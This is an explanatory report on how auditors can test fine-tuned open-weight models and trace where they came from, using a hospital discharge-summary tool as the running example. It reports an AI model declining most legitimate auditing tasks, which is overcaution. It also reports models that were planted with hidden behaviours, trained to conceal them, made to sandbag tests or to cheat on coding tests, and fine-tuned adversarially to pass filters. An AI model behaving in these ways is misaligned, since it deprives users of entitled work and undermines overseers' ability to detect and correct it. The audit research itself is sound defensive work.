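Another explanation is that different kinds of bad behaviour share a direction inside the model. A model's weights, or the internal activity they produce, can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions, and training moves that point. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculated the direction from an original model to a copy known to give unsafe answers. They then trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless examples from Dolly and measured how far its weights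 had moved in that direction at each step. The weights drifted steadily in the unsafe direction, and a safety score fell from about 5 to below 1. Most of the fall came late, after the drift had slowed, possibly because safety holds only until the drift passes a certain distance. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found stable results for the same model, but they used different training data and a different measure of safety.

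*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) summarises work on emergent misalignment in which models trained on different narrow datasets developed nearly the same internal direction, apparently because general misbehaviour is easier to learn than misbehaviour confined to one subject. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found moderate to high overlap between the internal changes on training prompts and those on unrelated prompts. They could also use a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to partly predict which questions it would later answer badly.

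*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether insecure code pushes a model's weights in the same direction as the harmful answers the model later gives. It compared the gradients of individual examples, which are the changes to the weights that training on each one would produce. In random pairs of one insecure and one secure example, the insecure one matched the harmful answers more closely 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model but only 60.4% in a Qwen model, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

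Reddy and colleagues used the same technique to score all 939,343 examples in a public post-training dataset, then removed the fifth that pushed models hardest towards unsafe answers. Models trained on the remainder were up to 22% less vulnerable to an automated attack, and their abilities mostly held up. Much of the removed material looked harmless, including arithmetic word problems and records of software tools failing. A firm that screened its clinical notes for offensive content would miss examples of this kind.

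Han and Takahashi found evidence against a simple version of this account. They measured how far the internal direction associated with refusal had turned in each published derivative, and found only a weak link with how much the model's four scores had deteriorated. Auditors therefore cannot yet replace behavioural tests with measurements of a model's internal geometry.

The remaining explanation, overfitting to an answer format, is the best supported where it applies, because it is visible in the output of the one-letter models. Format can also mislead researchers in less obvious ways. In *An Emergent Mirage*, a few good examples at first appeared to correct a misaligned model almost immediately, but most of the improvement depended on the length of the answers and largely disappeared once the researchers evened out the lengths. These mechanisms can operate together, and a firm that trains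 only on short summaries could encounter all of them.

### What the developer's result is still worth

An auditor can use the developer's refusal rate as a first guess about the adapted model, but has no grounds for reporting it as a finding. The auditor also cannot assume that the model has become less safe, because the direction of the change depends on the model, the data and the test. A small training budget is no assurance of safety either, because the laboratory fine-tunes described here used far less computation than the EU's one-third threshold. Before release, a developer can also test the worst that a hostile modifier could achieve. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, published in August 2025, describes one such test.

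The research is biased towards models that are cheap to train. Most of the refusal experiments used models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. That range suits the hospital's case but leaves much larger models poorly covered. Most of the experiments also relied on LoRA, and the two Canadian studies tested only in English.

The bias towards testing refusal matters more for the hospital. Researchers use harmful requests because they can collect them in bulk and a judge can label the answers quickly, but a discharge-summary tool seldom receives one. None of these experiments measured whether a fine-tuned model leaves important facts out of a summary, so the firm could repeat them all, get excellent results and still ship a model that omits penicillin allergies. To detect such omissions, it needs the comparison on patient records described earlier.

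## Experiments on how well audit methods find changes

Casper and colleagues point out that nobody has established a standard procedure for testing how open-weight models behave once someone has modified them. The auditor of the hospital's summary tool therefore has to put one together. A reasonable version has six steps:

1. Fix the claim and the version. "Safe for clinical use" is too vague to test, but "at least 99% of summaries list every drug allergy in the record" is either true or false of one set of weights with one prompt. The auditor writes down the pass mark, the test inputs and the scoring rule before seeing any results. (Proving that the hospital really runs those weights is a separate problem.)
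2. Give the base model and the adapted model the same inputs, with the same settings, and compare their answers.
3. Test the clinical task on records that resemble those of the hospital's patients, with clinicians checking the summaries.
4. Inspect the fine-tuning data and the weights, if the firm grants access.
5. Test the whole system as staff use it, including the search tool, the filters and the doctors' review.
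6. Report the failures, whatever remained untested, and how large a failure the tests could have missed.

Researchers have tried out most of these steps separately, often on models whose flaws they had planted themselves.

### Sampling error and rare failures

Suppose the auditor gives both models the same 1,000 harmful requests. The base model refuses 950 and the adapted model 900, a difference of 5 percentage points. If the two sets of answers were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

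√(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000 + 0.90 × 0.10 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0117

or 1.17 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about 2.7 to 7.3 points. The adapted model almost certainly refuses less often, but the loss could be small or fairly large.

The answers are not independent, however, because both models saw the same requests. Let b be the number of requests that only the base model refused, and c the number that only the adapted model refused. With n requests, the standard error becomes

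√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Here b − c is always 50. If the adapted model refused nothing that the base model had answered, b would be 50, c would be 0, and the interval would narrow to between 3.6 and 6.4 points. If the two models' refusals were unrelated, b would be about 95 and c about 45, and the interval would be the same as before. An adapted model usually refuses many of the same requests as its base, so pairing tends to give a more precise estimate from the same number of tests. It also gives the auditor a short list of changed answers to read.

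Neither interval covers the differences between training runs that the random-seed experiments revealed, so the result applies to one version of the weights.

The same reasoning applies to the clinical task. If the tool omits an allergy from 12 of 500 summaries, the omission rate is 2.4%, with a 95% interval of about 1.4% to 4.1%. The whole interval is above 1%, so the claim in step 1 fails.

A model with a perfect score may still fail occasionally. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 random trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.1%. An auditor who sees none can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below roughly 1 in 1,000. At close to that rate, a hospital that writes 30,000 summaries a year could still have about 30 omissions.

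The bound is of little use for failures that depend on something rare. Suppose the tool fails only on an unusual combination of drugs that appears in 1 record in 10,000. A random sample of 3,000 records has a 26% chance of including at least one such record. If somebody has planted a trigger, a phrase that switches on a hidden behaviour, they will have picked one that ordinary records never contain. The auditor should therefore add difficult cases, such as allergies that appear late in the record or under a misspelt drug name. The report should list the results for these cases separately, because they don't estimate the everyday failure rate.

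### Changes nobody thought to test for

A fixed set of test questions reveals only the kinds of change that its writer expected. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for looking for others. The original and altered models answer the same open-ended prompts, grouped by topic. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and describes a possible difference in plain words. A language model acting as judge then scores how well each of a set of new answers fits that description, without being told which model wrote it. The proposed difference is kept only if the scores separate the two models' answers better than chance would. Testing 135 proposals at the usual 5% level would produce about seven false findings by chance, so Pope and colleagues also applied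 a correction that limits the expected share of false findings among the proposals kept.

One trial compared a Llama model before and after ten facts in it were edited. A conventional yes-or-no questionnaire showed almost no change, but a comparison of free-form answers showed that the edited model often digressed into the politics of Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union, probably because one of the edits involved Albania's capital.

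The side effects an audit finds depend heavily on the choice of prompts. In tests for side effects in a model trained to forget Harry Potter, 135 groups of prompts about personality and values revealed no confirmed differences, while 50 groups of sentence-completion prompts revealed about ten.

Pope and colleagues warn that their method may miss rare failures because it examines typical answers. The missing allergy could be one such failure. In the earlier comparison, the adapted model omitted the allergy from 30 of 500 summaries, so 20 pairs would contain only one or two omissions, and the model proposing differences might not detect them. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, found that an improved version of this kind of comparison performed about as well as a more technical method based on the models' internal features.

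### Agents that read the training data

An auditor who has the fine-tuning data can look for the cause of a fault as well as its effects. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, used an agent, a language model that uses tools over many turns, for this kind of audit. Depending on the set-up, the agent could query the original and fine-tuned models, read the training data, run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests and adapt that benchmark to what it found in the data. It then gave the fine-tuned model a risk score from 0 to 10.

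The test set contained five benign fine-tunes and eight harmful ones whose training examples each looked harmless enough to pass a content filter. The agent audited each fine-tune 20 times in every set-up, for a total of 260 audits per set-up. The table shows how often the agent caught a harmful fine-tune when the alarm threshold allowed false alarms in 1% of benign audits.

| What the agent could use | Harmful fine-tunes detected |
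|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% |
| Standard benchmark | 19.4% |
| Training data | 23.1% |
| Questions and training data | 20.3% |
| Questions, training data and adaptable benchmark | 47.7% |
| The same, plus summaries of the whole dataset | 4.2% |
| The same, plus the ability to run code | 56.2% |

Questioning the models was nearly useless on its own, because many of the harmful ones behaved normally until someone approached them in a particular way. The agent learned what that way was from the training data and used the adaptable benchmark to check.

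The drop to 4.2% is a reason to doubt the precision of all these figures. The same set-up caught 59.5% when Egler and colleagues allowed 5% false alarms. Each set-up had only 100 benign audits, so a 1% false-alarm rate allows only one false alarm, and a few high scores on harmless models can raise the threshold enough to eliminate most of the detections. The 56.2% figure could be just as sensitive.

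Even if the agent's 56% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate are accurate, an alarm alone would not be reliable evidence that a model is malicious. Suppose 100 of 10,000 published fine-tunes are malicious. The agent would flag 56 of them and miss 44, and it would also flag 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 56 of its 155 alarms, or about 36%, would be correct. If the true false-alarm rate were 5%, which 100 audits of five models can't rule out, only about 10% of alarms would be correct. Such alarms may be good enough for choosing which models to examine further, but not for accusing a supplier.

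Some of the false alarms had a basis in fact. One of the benign fine-tunes used the Alpaca dataset, which weakened refusals in Qi and colleagues' experiments. The agent's task was to detect malicious training, so an alarm about accidental damage would count as a mistake. It would still be useful to a hospital, which cares about what the model does, whatever the firm intended.

Egler and colleagues studied only GPT models that they had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. An auditor of an open-weight model could also examine the weights.

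### Comparing the models' internals

Model diffing is the search for differences between the internal workings of two related models, usually the same model before and after fine-tuning. As a language model processes text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary text and calculated, for each of the first five tokens,

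δ = average of (h_adapted − h_base)

where h stands for the activations at the middle layer. The text had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, but δ did. When the researchers translated it into words, a model that had learned false facts about baking yielded "culinary". When they added a magnified δ to a model's activations as it wrote, the output resembled the fine-tuning data.

A language-model agent given these activation results identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models, after at most five exchanges with each. The best agent without the activation results managed 39% with up to 50 exchanges. The method also worked on a smaller set of models when they were compared with the version from before post-training, which would help an auditor who wasn't sure which version the firm had started from.

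These traces come from narrow training. When Minder and colleagues mixed an equal amount of unrelated text into the training data, no agent's average score exceeded the score for naming the general topic. Broad training of the kind that turns a model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. The firm's 50 million tokens of clinical notes are fairly narrow, so they would probably leave a trace. But the auditor might learn only that the model was trained on clinical notes, which the firm already says, and not a much finer detail such as whether some of the sample summaries left out allergies.

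It can also be hard to tell which differences matter. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes how hard it is to attribute a feature of a fine-tuned model to the fine-tuning itself. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) addressed a related problem in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. They built five 4-billion-parameter models with hidden behaviours that a trigger switched on. For each, they trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two results that had looked like detections also appeared in the controls, so in those cases the method had detected the fine-tuning rather than the hidden behaviour.

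An auditor could use this idea by fine-tuning the base model on sample summaries that clinicians have checked, then comparing the result with the firm's model. A difference between those two models would be much better evidence of a problem than a difference between the firm's model and the base model.

Petrowitsch and colleagues compared methods that look for changes in a model's weights, activations and output. The output method comes from *Diff Mining* (2026). It ranks the tokens that the adapted model favours more than the base model does on unrelated text, and needs only the scores that each model gives to possible next tokens. It did as well as any other method on models that were not evasive. But the output and activation methods missed the behaviour of some evasive models, the weight methods missed that of others, and no single method worked against every kind of evasion. An auditor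 who suspects sabotage should therefore examine the weights and at least one of the other two sources. The scoring also overstated how well every method would work in a real audit, because it measured how high a telltale word ranked in the results, and a real auditor would not know which word to look for.

### Finding behaviours that researchers have planted

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to discover it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams succeeded. It also describes a less encouraging result from *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), in which some models deliberately underperformed on tests. Auditors who could only send inputs and read outputs failed to identify those models. The game also included harmless models, so that a team could not win by suspecting every model.

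Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues used a language-model agent instead. They built 56 target models from a 70-billion-parameter Llama. Each model has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or deferring to users who are wrong, and was then trained not to admit it. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, ending each run with ten guesses about the model's behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

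The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a second language model to write varied fragments of text, which the target continued outside its usual chat format. Tools for examining the target's internals helped with some models but never matched the best tools that worked from outputs.

This seems to contradict Minder and colleagues, who found that internal evidence more than doubled the success rate. One likely reason is that none of the internal tools in AuditBench compared the target with its base model, a comparison that an open-weight release makes possible. Training methods probably matter too. Half of the AuditBench models learned their behaviour from example conversations mixed with an equal number of ordinary ones, and such mixing weakened the traces in Minder and colleagues' experiments. In AuditBench, internal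 tools were most useful on models trained on documents describing the behaviour, without such mixing.

The agent's success rate also depended heavily on how the model had learned to hide its behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of target and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest type, most tools made the agent do worse than it did with conversation alone.

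Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the agent often failed to use the tools and evidence available to it. In two thirds of the runs that offered a basic text-continuation tool, the agent never used it. In other runs, a tool revealed features related to programming contests in a model that cheated on coding tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A tool that works well for its developers may therefore add little to an audit by someone else.

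The success rates also overstate what an auditor could conclude in practice. Ten guesses are generous, and because every target had something to find, the benchmark doesn't measure how often the agent would report a problem in a sound model.

### Small clinical networks

In Liu and Yang's *Computation, not weight access* (2026), access to the weights made no measurable difference to the audits. They trained small networks, with 105 to 38,401 weights, to predict death within a month of a type of brain haemorrhage. The patients were simulated, so Liu and Yang could plant a relationship in the data, such as a risk that climbs once a laboratory value passes a threshold. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then audited the networks with a calculator that gave it either the weights or only the network's predictions.

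Astra recovered the planted relationship in all 39 runs and reported none in 21 runs on networks without one. In a separate test, the training records understated deaths among women farmers over 65. Astra found that group in all six runs, three with the weights and three without. A simple search program took under a second to find the same group, though it put the age boundary at 70. The program had an advantage because Liu and Yang designed it knowing what kind of group to look for.

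This result is useful to a hospital buying a risk calculator, since the vendor could permit a thorough audit without handing over its weights. It is much weaker evidence about the 8-billion-parameter model that writes the discharge summaries. Liu and Yang's networks took at most 20 numbers as input and returned a single risk. An auditor can vary each number across its range, and because the networks respond smoothly, a few thousand queries show how they behave between the tested values. An auditor can't cover text this way, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ prompts of just ten tokens, and changing one token can change the answer completely. Evidence from the weights or activations may therefore reveal things that an auditor would never find by querying the model.

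The hospital's model is also about 200,000 times the size of the largest network in the study. Liu and Yang caution that their results may not apply to real clinical data, other kinds of model or problems of unknown form.

Another finding does apply to any audit that relies on a language model. Without the calculator and with only a one-sentence standing instruction, Astra declined 17 of 21 tasks that involved auditing or repairing a network, on the grounds that they had no unique answer. With a fuller instruction, it declined none of 24. An auditor who recorded those refusals as "no problem found" would have been badly misled.

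### Testing the whole system

Neumann and Singh (2026) argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that audits usually examine either a model or a finished application, and so overlook how the parts affect one another. In their hypothetical example, an employee tells a workplace chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a separate service classifies the case as a mental health crisis, and an open-weight model writes a reply suited to a crisis. The employee's moment of stress leads to a formal report, even though each part may have done what its maker intended.

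The hospital's tool could fail in the same way. Suppose the search tool abbreviates allergies to standard codes to save space, and the firm fine-tuned the model on notes that write them out in full. The invented figures below show how often each combination omits an allergy.

| | Allergies spelled out | Allergies as codes |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1% | 1% |
| Adapted model | 1% | 6% |

The firm tests its model on notes written in full and finds nothing wrong. The hospital checks the search tool and finds every code accurate. The failure appears only when the adapted model reads codes, so even comparing the base and adapted models on ordinary notes would show no difference.

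Testing the complete tool would reveal the 6% rate but not its cause. To find the cause, the auditor has to swap one part at a time while keeping the others fixed, as in the table. The work grows quickly, because five parts with two versions each can be combined in 32 ways. A practical compromise is to test the combination the hospital uses, then replace each part in turn. The auditor needs both the firm and the hospital to cooperate for this.

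The auditor could test the doctors' review in a trial that affects no patients, by removing allergies from some summaries and counting how many omissions the doctors notice in their usual working conditions. If the tool omits an allergy from 2.4% of summaries and doctors catch four in five of these omissions, about 1 summary in 200 still goes out with an allergy missing.

### From planted flaws to natural ones

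Researchers plant flaws so that they know what an audit should find, but the success rate on planted flaws does not estimate the share of natural flaws that an audit would find. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their narrow training may leave clearer traces than a problem that emerges gradually from varied data. In other ways, planted flaws may be harder to find. Nobody taught the firm's model to hide that it misses allergies, so a simple test on patient records could expose the problem if someone thought to run it. The agent in AuditBench, by contrast, knew that there was a behaviour to find.

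A method's failure to find planted flaws is more informative than its success. If it misses an obvious flaw that the auditor planted, then finding nothing wrong with the firm's model is very weak evidence that the model is sound. To check a method, the auditor can fine-tune several copies of the base model on clinical summaries, some on sets where every summary lists allergies and others on sets where 1%, 5% or 20% of the summaries omit them. A colleague then shuffles the copies so that the auditor doesn't know which is which, and the auditor runs the same tests on them as on the firm's model. If the tests pick out the 5% and 20% copies but not the 1% copies, the auditor can report this, and the hospital will know roughly what share of the firm's training summaries could omit allergies without the tests detecting it.

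## Proving which model was used and how it was changed

Every test in the previous section applies only to the weights on the auditor's computer. The hospital also has to know whether the same weights draft its summaries, and an auditor tracing a fault has to know where the weights came from. The firm might make four claims about these questions, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

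| Claim | Technique | What the technique assumes |
|---|---|---|
| These are the weights the firm named | Compare hashes and check a signature | The auditor has the right hash or key |
| They descend from the named base model | Subtract the base weights, or run a statistical lineage test | Nobody has disguised the weights in a way that defeats the test |
| The firm trained them on the stated data by the stated method | Recompute parts of the training | The firm fixed its records before it knew which parts the auditor would check |
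| The test report came from running them | Repeat the test, or obtain a hardware attestation or cryptographic proof | The auditor can get the weights, or trusts the chip or the proof system |

### Hashes, signatures and bills of materials

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, such as the 64 characters produced by the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, changing a single weight gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to build a different file with the same string. If the auditor's hash of the tested file matches the hospital's hash of the file it runs, the files are identical.

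A hash mismatch is less informative than a match. Quantizing a model changes its hash, but so does saving the same weights in another file format. The auditor then needs other evidence to find out what changed.

The auditor also needs a reliable hash to compare against. If the firm supplies both the file and its hash, a match shows only that the download arrived intact. A digital signature adds evidence of who issued the file. The firm signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Large models usually come in several files, so the firm would list each file's hash and sign the list. The hospital still has to assume that nobody has stolen the private key and that the public key belongs to the firm.

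A bill of materials, the machine-readable list of ingredients described earlier, is much more useful when it contains hashes, because a hash identifies one exact file. A description such as "based on an open 8-billion-parameter model" could fit dozens. If the developer later announces a flaw, the hospital can search its lists for the affected file. The firm can also record a hash of its clinical notes without revealing them, and an auditor who later sees the notes can check that they are the same ones. However, the firm can still leave a dataset off the list, even if the list is signed.

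If the firm cooperates, hashes can also help show which base model an adapted model came from. When the firm ships its LoRA correction as a separate file, the auditor can hash the accompanying base model and check the result against the developer's published hash. If the firm has already added the correction to the weights, it can give the auditor the correction's two matrices, B and A. The auditor can then add their product to the base weights, W₀, and check that W₀ + BA matches the delivered weights, allowing for rounding. Statistical tests are for cases where the firm does not cooperate or someone disputes its account.

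### Testing descent from the weights

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test whose null hypothesis is that two models were trained from separate random starting weights. The test calculates how unlikely the similarity between the models would be if that were true.

The method relies on a symmetry in how these models work. Each layer contains thousands of hidden units, each with its own row of weights. The order of the units is arbitrary, so someone can shuffle them, rearrange the connected weights to match, and get a model that gives exactly the same answers. If two models started from separate random weights, unit 1 in the first therefore doesn't correspond to unit 1 in the second. Fine-tuning changes the units' weights but keeps the units in the same order.

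The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, so that the total similarity is as high as possible. It then calculates the rank correlation

r = 1 − 6 Σdᵢ² / (h(h² − 1))

where h is the number of units and dᵢ is the difference between the two unit numbers in pair i. If every unit pairs with its namesake, all the differences are zero and r is 1. For unrelated models the pairing is random and r is close to 0. Because the distribution of r under random pairing is known, the test gives a p-value, the probability of a correlation at least this high between independent models. Zhu and colleagues then combine the p-values from all the layers.

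They tried this on the 210 possible pairs of 21 models with the same 7-billion-parameter architecture. The test identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the computer to represent (below about 10⁻³⁰⁸). One of the related models, Llemma, had received 750 billion tokens of further training, 15,000 times as many as the software firm used. The same method linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Meta's Llama 2.

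Zhu and colleagues also trained two models on the same data from different random starts, to see whether similar training alone would make the tests flag them as related. Of 16 p-values from four tests at four stages of training, one was below 0.05, at 0.027, about what chance would produce. An auditor should set a far stricter threshold than 5%, and could still identify related models because their p-values were so small.

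Shuffling the hidden units after fine-tuning defeats the test without affecting the model's answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a more robust version for models with a common type of layer, in which two tables of weights feed the same hidden units. It pairs the units using each table separately, then checks whether the two sets of pairings agree. Someone who shuffled one table would have to shuffle the other in the same way to keep the model's answers unchanged, so the pairings would still agree. This version also works across different architectures, and it still detected the relationship after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch. Its output isn't mathematically guaranteed to be a valid p-value, but it behaved much as a p-value should on the 141 unrelated pairs.

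Neither version of the test detects distillation, because both treat a model trained from scratch on another model's answers as independent. A weight test also wouldn't reveal that a chatbot had influenced the firm's sample summaries. The tests don't show which of two related models came first, or whether both descend from a third.

### Testing descent from outputs

An auditor who can only send requests to a model needs a different test. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) give the suspected parent and child models the same random prompts, chosen to have no obvious continuation, and ask each model for one token. The test statistic, μ, is the share of prompts on which the two models give the same token.

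Unrelated models agree fairly often too, so the method also measures how often the child agrees with each of several control models known not to be its ancestors. For each control, the null hypothesis is that the child agrees with the suspected parent no more often than with the control. The test is positive for descent only if it rejects all of these hypotheses, after a correction that keeps the overall risk of a false rejection at 5%.

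Suppose the firm's model agrees with the base model on 620 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control on 480. If we treat the two shares as independent, the standard error of their difference is about 0.022. The gap of 0.14 is more than six standard errors, much too large to be due to sampling chance.

The test covered two collections totaling over 600 models, which ranged from 30 million to 4 billion parameters. It found 80% to 90% of the true relationships, and 90% to 95% of its positive results were right. In the larger collection, 383 of the 531 models were derivatives. A larger share of positive results will be wrong where derivatives are rarer, as with the auditing agent's alarms.

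The 5% limit covers only sampling error. Two independently built medical models may agree because they learned from similar text, and if all the controls are general-purpose models, ordinary medical agreement will look like descent. Heavy fine-tuning can hide a real relationship, and so can a control that secretly descends from the same parent. Nikolić and colleagues also assume that whoever modified the model isn't trying to evade the test. In the 7-billion-parameter experiment, Zhu and colleagues found that the outputs of one Llama 2 descendant differed more from Llama 2's than those of two unrelated models did. An auditor who can get the weights should prefer them to outputs.

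### Pangu and Qwen

Huawei released its Pangu Pro MoE model on 30 June 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. Within days a group calling itself HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had built it from Qwen2.5-14B, a model from Huawei's Chinese rival Alibaba. The suspected method was upcycling, which turns an ordinary model into a "mixture of experts", a larger model that uses only some of its weights for each token.

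In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) based the allegation on how widely the numbers in a model's weight matrices were spread (their standard deviation). They measured this in each layer for the four matrices that control how the model relates words to one another, which gave four curves running from the first layer to the last. They then rescaled the curves and correlated those of different models. The correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs among the 12 models they compared fell between 0.3 and 0.7. Models that were openly derived from others, including one that Alibaba had upcycled, kept curves similar to their parents'.

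Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the allegation on 5 July. It said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). zhangxinyue (2025) reported on the news site TMTPost that the accusers had also pointed to an Alibaba copyright notice in Huawei's published code. Huawei acknowledged that some basic components drew on open-source code and said it had followed the licences. The notice is good evidence that Huawei reused code, but not that it copied the weights, which are separate files, because a company can use another's code to train a model from scratch.

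The correlation of 0.927 is harder to explain away, but it is weaker evidence than it appears. Qwen models correlated with one another at 0.4 to 0.9, and some of them probably share a training recipe without sharing weights. A similar recipe at Huawei might therefore produce a high correlation too. The layers also provide less evidence than their number suggests. When two models had different numbers of layers, Yoon and colleagues filled in the missing points by assuming that the curves change smoothly. If the curves do change smoothly, neighbouring layers are not independent observations, and a standard significance calculation will overstate how unlikely a match is by chance.

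Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, note that the method produces a similarity score without a true p-value, so someone has to choose a threshold using models of known origin. They found it 99.6% accurate on a public benchmark of such models. Their own test, which does give a p-value, compares the lists of numbers that two models use to represent the words they share. It can still detect a relationship after a change of vocabulary. When they gave a small Qwen model a new vocabulary and trained it further, the test missed the relationship after 1.64 billion tokens but found very strong evidence of it after 3.28 billion. This is relevant because Pangu and Qwen split text into tokens differently. Zhang and Goldstein list Pangu's origin as "unclear".

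The published evidence justifies suspicion but not a finding of copying. HonestAGI's paper disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder reported that an archived copy remained available. Since both companies published their weights, researchers can repeat the measurement or run a stronger test without relying on either side. Huawei could also help settle the matter by giving an independent examiner versions of the model saved early in training. If the model began from random weights, the earliest versions should show no relationship to Qwen.

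### Composer and Kimi

The second case was settled without statistics. Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, launched its Composer 2 model on 19 March 2026 (Bloomberg, *AI Coding Startup Cursor Plans New Model to Rival Anthropic*, 2026). The announcement did not name a base model. VentureBeat reported that a developer who intercepted the product's requests found an identifier containing "kimi-k2p5-rl". Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

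Cursor's Lee Robinson confirmed the connection within hours. Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement on 20 March, which Willison (2026) reproduces, and said that Cursor used Kimi through the hosting company Fireworks AI "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger said that "it was a miss" not to mention Kimi from the start, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026). Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) then named Kimi K2.5 as the base and described two further stages of training. The first was continued pre-training on mostly code. The second was reinforcement learning on programming tasks, in which the model tries solutions and training favours the better ones. Cursor named the base model of the next version, Composer 2.5, on its product page.

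This was a failure of disclosure, and both companies say Cursor had permission. The identifier alone would have been weak evidence, because anyone can give a file any name. It became convincing when both companies, which had direct knowledge, confirmed it. Outsiders could not test Composer 2's weights because they could use the model but not download it. Cursor's training also went far beyond the light changes that the output test assumes.

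The Decoder reports that Kimi accounted for a quarter of Composer 2's pre-training, but Robinson's post, reproduced by Dataconomy, says that about a quarter of the computation spent on the final model came from the base. On that figure, Cursor used roughly three times as much computation as Moonshot had, nine times the EU's one-third threshold. Composer 2 is therefore a rare case of a modification large enough to make Cursor the provider of a new model under the Commission's guidelines, if Cursor places it on the EU market.

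### Recomputing parts of the training

Cursor's report describes its training in detail, but readers have to take the description on trust. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, a system meant to make such descriptions checkable. AFTUNE is designed for customers who supply the data and settings and pay a cloud company to do the fine-tuning. The company might skip steps to save money, use a different model or insert a hidden behaviour.

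AFTUNE divides the training run into blocks, each covering a few neighbouring layers for a few consecutive steps. Checking a block works like this:

1. During training, the company saves the values that pass into and out of the block: the activations going forwards and the gradients (the correction signals) coming back. It also saves the weights and the optimizer's internal state at the block's first and last steps. If storage is short, it can save the weights less often and reconstruct them later.
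2. It sends the customer hashes of these values. From then on it can't alter the saved values without causing a mismatch.
3. After training, the customer chooses which blocks to check.
4. A secure area of a processor, which even the cloud company cannot tamper with, loads a chosen block and confirms that the saved values match the hashes.
5. It repeats the block's calculations from the saved starting point and compares the results with the saved end point. Small differences are acceptable, because different processors round numbers differently.

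Neighbouring blocks share a boundary, so the end of one has to match the start of the next. Separate checks can therefore together provide evidence about the whole run, without the secure area having to hold the whole model.

Jin and colleagues measured the added time and storage on Llama 3.1 8B. Ordinary training on 2,048 examples took 62.8 seconds. With blocks of four layers and eight steps, it took 76.1 seconds, 21% longer, and produced 146 gigabytes of records. Checking one block took 48 seconds, plus up to 15 seconds of preparation. Other block sizes added 18% to 36% to the training time. If the firm's notes average 500 tokens, its 50 million tokens make 100,000 examples. At the same rate, the records would fill about 7 terabytes, which is inconvenient but affordable for a company selling a medical device.

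The chance of detecting misconduct depends on how many blocks it affects. These figures are for the same model and block size:

| Misconduct | Blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping 25% of the training steps | 5%, at random | 87.3% |
| Replacing 10% of the training examples | 20%, at random | 35.9% |
| Replacing 10% of the training examples | 10% of those that receive the data | 97.8% |
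| Altering 10% of the weights | 50%, at random | 50.0% |

Jin and colleagues calculated these probabilities from the smallest number of blocks that each kind of misconduct would have to affect, rather than by counting detections in repeated trials. In the last row that number is one, so checking half the blocks gives an even chance of finding the misconduct.

Spot checks follow the same arithmetic as the search for rare failures in the previous section. If 5% of the blocks are false and an auditor checks 60, each picked at random, the chance of finding at least one false block is

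1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95

or about 95%. At the speeds above, the 60 checks would take roughly an hour on one machine. If only 0.1% of the blocks are false, the same 60 checks have a 6% chance of finding one, and the auditor would need about 3,000 checks to get back to 95%. Spot checks are therefore good at catching a company that cuts corners throughout, and poor at catching one that makes a single well-placed change.

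The calculation also assumes that the company can't predict which blocks the customer will check. If the customer starts checking during training, the company may notice a pattern and cheat on other blocks, so Jin and colleagues recommend waiting until training ends.

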